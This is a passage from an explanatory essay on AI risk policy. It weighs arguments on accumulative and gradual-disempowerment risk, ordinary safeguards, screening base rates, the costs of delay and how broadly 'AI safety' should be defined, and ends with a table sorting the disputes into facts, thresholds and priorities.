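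Kasirzadeh answers two other objections. The first is that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic supports her claim about how fast a crisis can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years. The second objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms will combine. She considers this complexity an advantage because it directs attention to early warning signs, and she calls for simulations to test the idea. The hypothesis will be hard to use for deciding which products to restrict until someone can say which measurements would count against it.

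### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a more specific reason why society might lose the ability to correct itself. Their argument, slightly shortened, is:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work.
2. If AI replaces that work, the institutions need people less, and people have less power to influence them.
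3. Losses of influence over the economy, government and culture make one another worse.
4. People could therefore lose control of their future permanently, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Most people can spend money because they can do useful work. A government that raised most of its taxes from AI companies' profits would have less reason to listen to citizens. In one of the two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues distinguish, people stay comfortable but have a shrinking say in what the economy produces. In the other, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

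Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends mainly on general AI. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved into other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect a different result from AI because it may compete with people at nearly all mental work. They note that people have already handed some decisions to algorithms, in trading, logistics and product recommendation, but describe these as a small share of the total. Many separate narrow systems could in theory replace most workers, but somebody would have to build each one and coordinate them all.

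Jedlička's objection applies here too, since people losing their jobs and influence would have strong reasons to resist. The reply is that companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion before resistance succeeded. This is plausible, given how long the tobacco industry delayed regulation, although it was eventually regulated.

If the argument is right, checking individual products won't prevent the harm. A limit on order size or a better hospital score would do almost nothing about gradual loss of control, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies as unintentional and involving many systems. Much of the response would instead consist of managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

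### The case for ordinary safeguards

In his 2021 post, Ngo also considered what would happen if a single AI system managed the internet or the electricity grid, so that one bug or virus could disable it. He called this "a fairly predictable problem that normal mechanisms will handle", especially since people already distrust AI and doubt its reliability. He reasoned that people take precautions against dangers they can foresee. One reader objected that somebody might use narrow AI to manipulate the stock market, and cited the 2010 crash as evidence that markets are fragile.

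Normal mechanisms for correcting failures have a mixed record. CrowdStrike fixed its faulty update and Boeing fixed MCAS, but only after the failures had caused harm. So Ngo is probably right that society can recover from failures like these, but that does not mean the harm beforehand is tolerable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend the ordinary approach more fully in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI affects the world only when people use it, and that organizations adopt it slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, which gives people time to find problems and adjust. They therefore recommend policies that make society more resilient, and warn against drastic restrictions based on speculative forecasts.

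"AI as Normal Technology" uses Epic's original sepsis model to show why high-stakes fields need caution. The model's inputs included whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, so it sometimes flagged sepsis that the doctor already suspected. But the case is also evidence against the claim that these fields adopt AI slowly, because hundreds of hospitals were using the model before the Michigan researchers published their test of it. Trading firms have also adopted automation quickly, since speed earns them money.

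The normal approach works best when people can see the harm and trace its cause. Critch and Russell mention lead in food, which regulators now control. It can slowly damage people's mental health even when the amount in each meal is too small to notice. Leaded petrol had a similar history. American drivers used it for about 70 years before a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. A normal technology can therefore do enormous harm before normal safeguards stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't deny this, since they take inequality, discrimination and loss of trust seriously as large-scale risks and mostly dispute forecasts of superintelligence.

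### Limited attention and the cost of delay

Even people who worry about everyday systems may not want regulators to treat all of them as potential causes of catastrophe. Regulators and researchers have limited time, and a label that applies to every product doesn't help them decide what to examine first.

Suppose a country has 10,000 AI products, 10 of which could cause large-scale harm. A screening test identifies 90% of the dangerous products and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 9 dangerous products and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct. Staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings, as hospital staff learn to ignore sepsis alerts.

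This argument is a good reason to avoid a very broad label, but not much of a reason to ignore everyday products. A regulator could begin by asking how much money or how many people each product affects at once, whether it acts without approval, and whether many users depend on the same model. A large trading program would then get much higher priority for review than a restaurant recommender. Kasirzadeh also accepts that not every social risk from AI has existential implications.

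Withholding a useful system also causes harm. At the detection rates in the Swedish breast-screening trial, a country that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 fewer cancers if it delayed the system by a year, though not all of those cancers would have caused illness.

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organization, used simulations to compare allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Earlier use saved more lives in most of their scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars would be at least slightly safer than human drivers from the start.

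That condition answers the argument from delay, because early use saves lives only if the system is better than what it replaces, and someone has to test it to find out. Testing also doesn't require withholding a system everywhere. The Swedish researchers used AI for a randomly chosen half of the women, so many of them could benefit during the trial. A firm can start a trading program with low limits and raise them as evidence accumulates. This gradual approach is much less useful for shared software updates, which can reach every user before anyone knows they are faulty.

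### What counts as AI safety

The same disagreement affects who researches these products and who funds that research. Many people in AI safety define the field by its concern with catastrophic or existential risk from future systems, a definition that leaves problems such as biased health scores to other fields.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that defining AI safety in terms of existential risk may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who reject existential forecasts resist safety measures in general. To find out what safety researchers study, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work and followed references from 11 influential papers. They began with 2,783 papers and kept 383. The largest group of these dealt with noisy or unusual data. Other common topics included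 poor monitoring and badly specified systems, and all of these are practical problems that affect products already in use.

The search method explains part of this result. The search used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and research on robustness is often about noisy data. It ended on 1 November 2023 and left out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these limits. They also excluded papers that applied only to one specific field, which probably removed much of the work on hospital scores and trading programs. The review is good evidence that AI safety research extends well beyond existential risk, but it can't show how much of that research concerns everyday commercial systems.

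Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to separate fields. They want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

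One worry is that including everyday systems in AI safety would take attention away from the worst risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented the most harm, but it wouldn't get priority automatically. They suspect that it wouldn't always come first. Their reply is sound in principle, but applying it requires funders to compare a measured reduction in hospital errors with an estimated reduction in the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If funders tend to favour what they can measure, a broader field could neglect catastrophic risks for the reason Christiano gave.

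Some critics make the opposite complaint, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms happening now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

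The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but they measured what people said shortly after reading headlines. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have fixed budgets, so talk of extinction could still draw laws and money away from the harms of everyday products, even if the public worries about both.

### Facts, thresholds and priorities

Some of these disputes would survive complete agreement about how the systems behave. Others are about matters that researchers could investigate.

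| Dispute | Mainly about | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does accumulated damage weaken society's ability to repair it? | Facts | Long-term data on how institutions recover from repeated shocks |
| Do organizations adopt AI slowly where errors are costly? | Facts | Records of how many hospitals, banks and grids adopt a product before outsiders test it |
| Does talk of extinction distract from present harm? | Facts | Studies of budgets and laws as well as opinions |
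| Is a two-minute market crash a catastrophe? | Thresholds | A stated number of deaths or losses |
| Is a news feed steering society? | Definitions | Agreement on whether steering requires choosing actions for their long-term effects |
| Should a safety researcher work on hospital scores or future AI? | Priorities, and facts about probability | Better estimates of how much harm each kind of work prevents |

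Disputes about priorities often contain a hidden disagreement about facts. Suppose one project would certainly save 400 lives by improving hospital software, and another would slightly reduce the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people. The second project saves more lives on average if it reduces that chance by more than 1 in 25,000. Someone who thinks the reduction is 1 in 10,000 expects the project to save 1,000 lives, while someone who thinks it is 1 in 100,000 expects 100. These two people could value every life equally and still choose different projects. No record of past accidents is long enough to show who is right.
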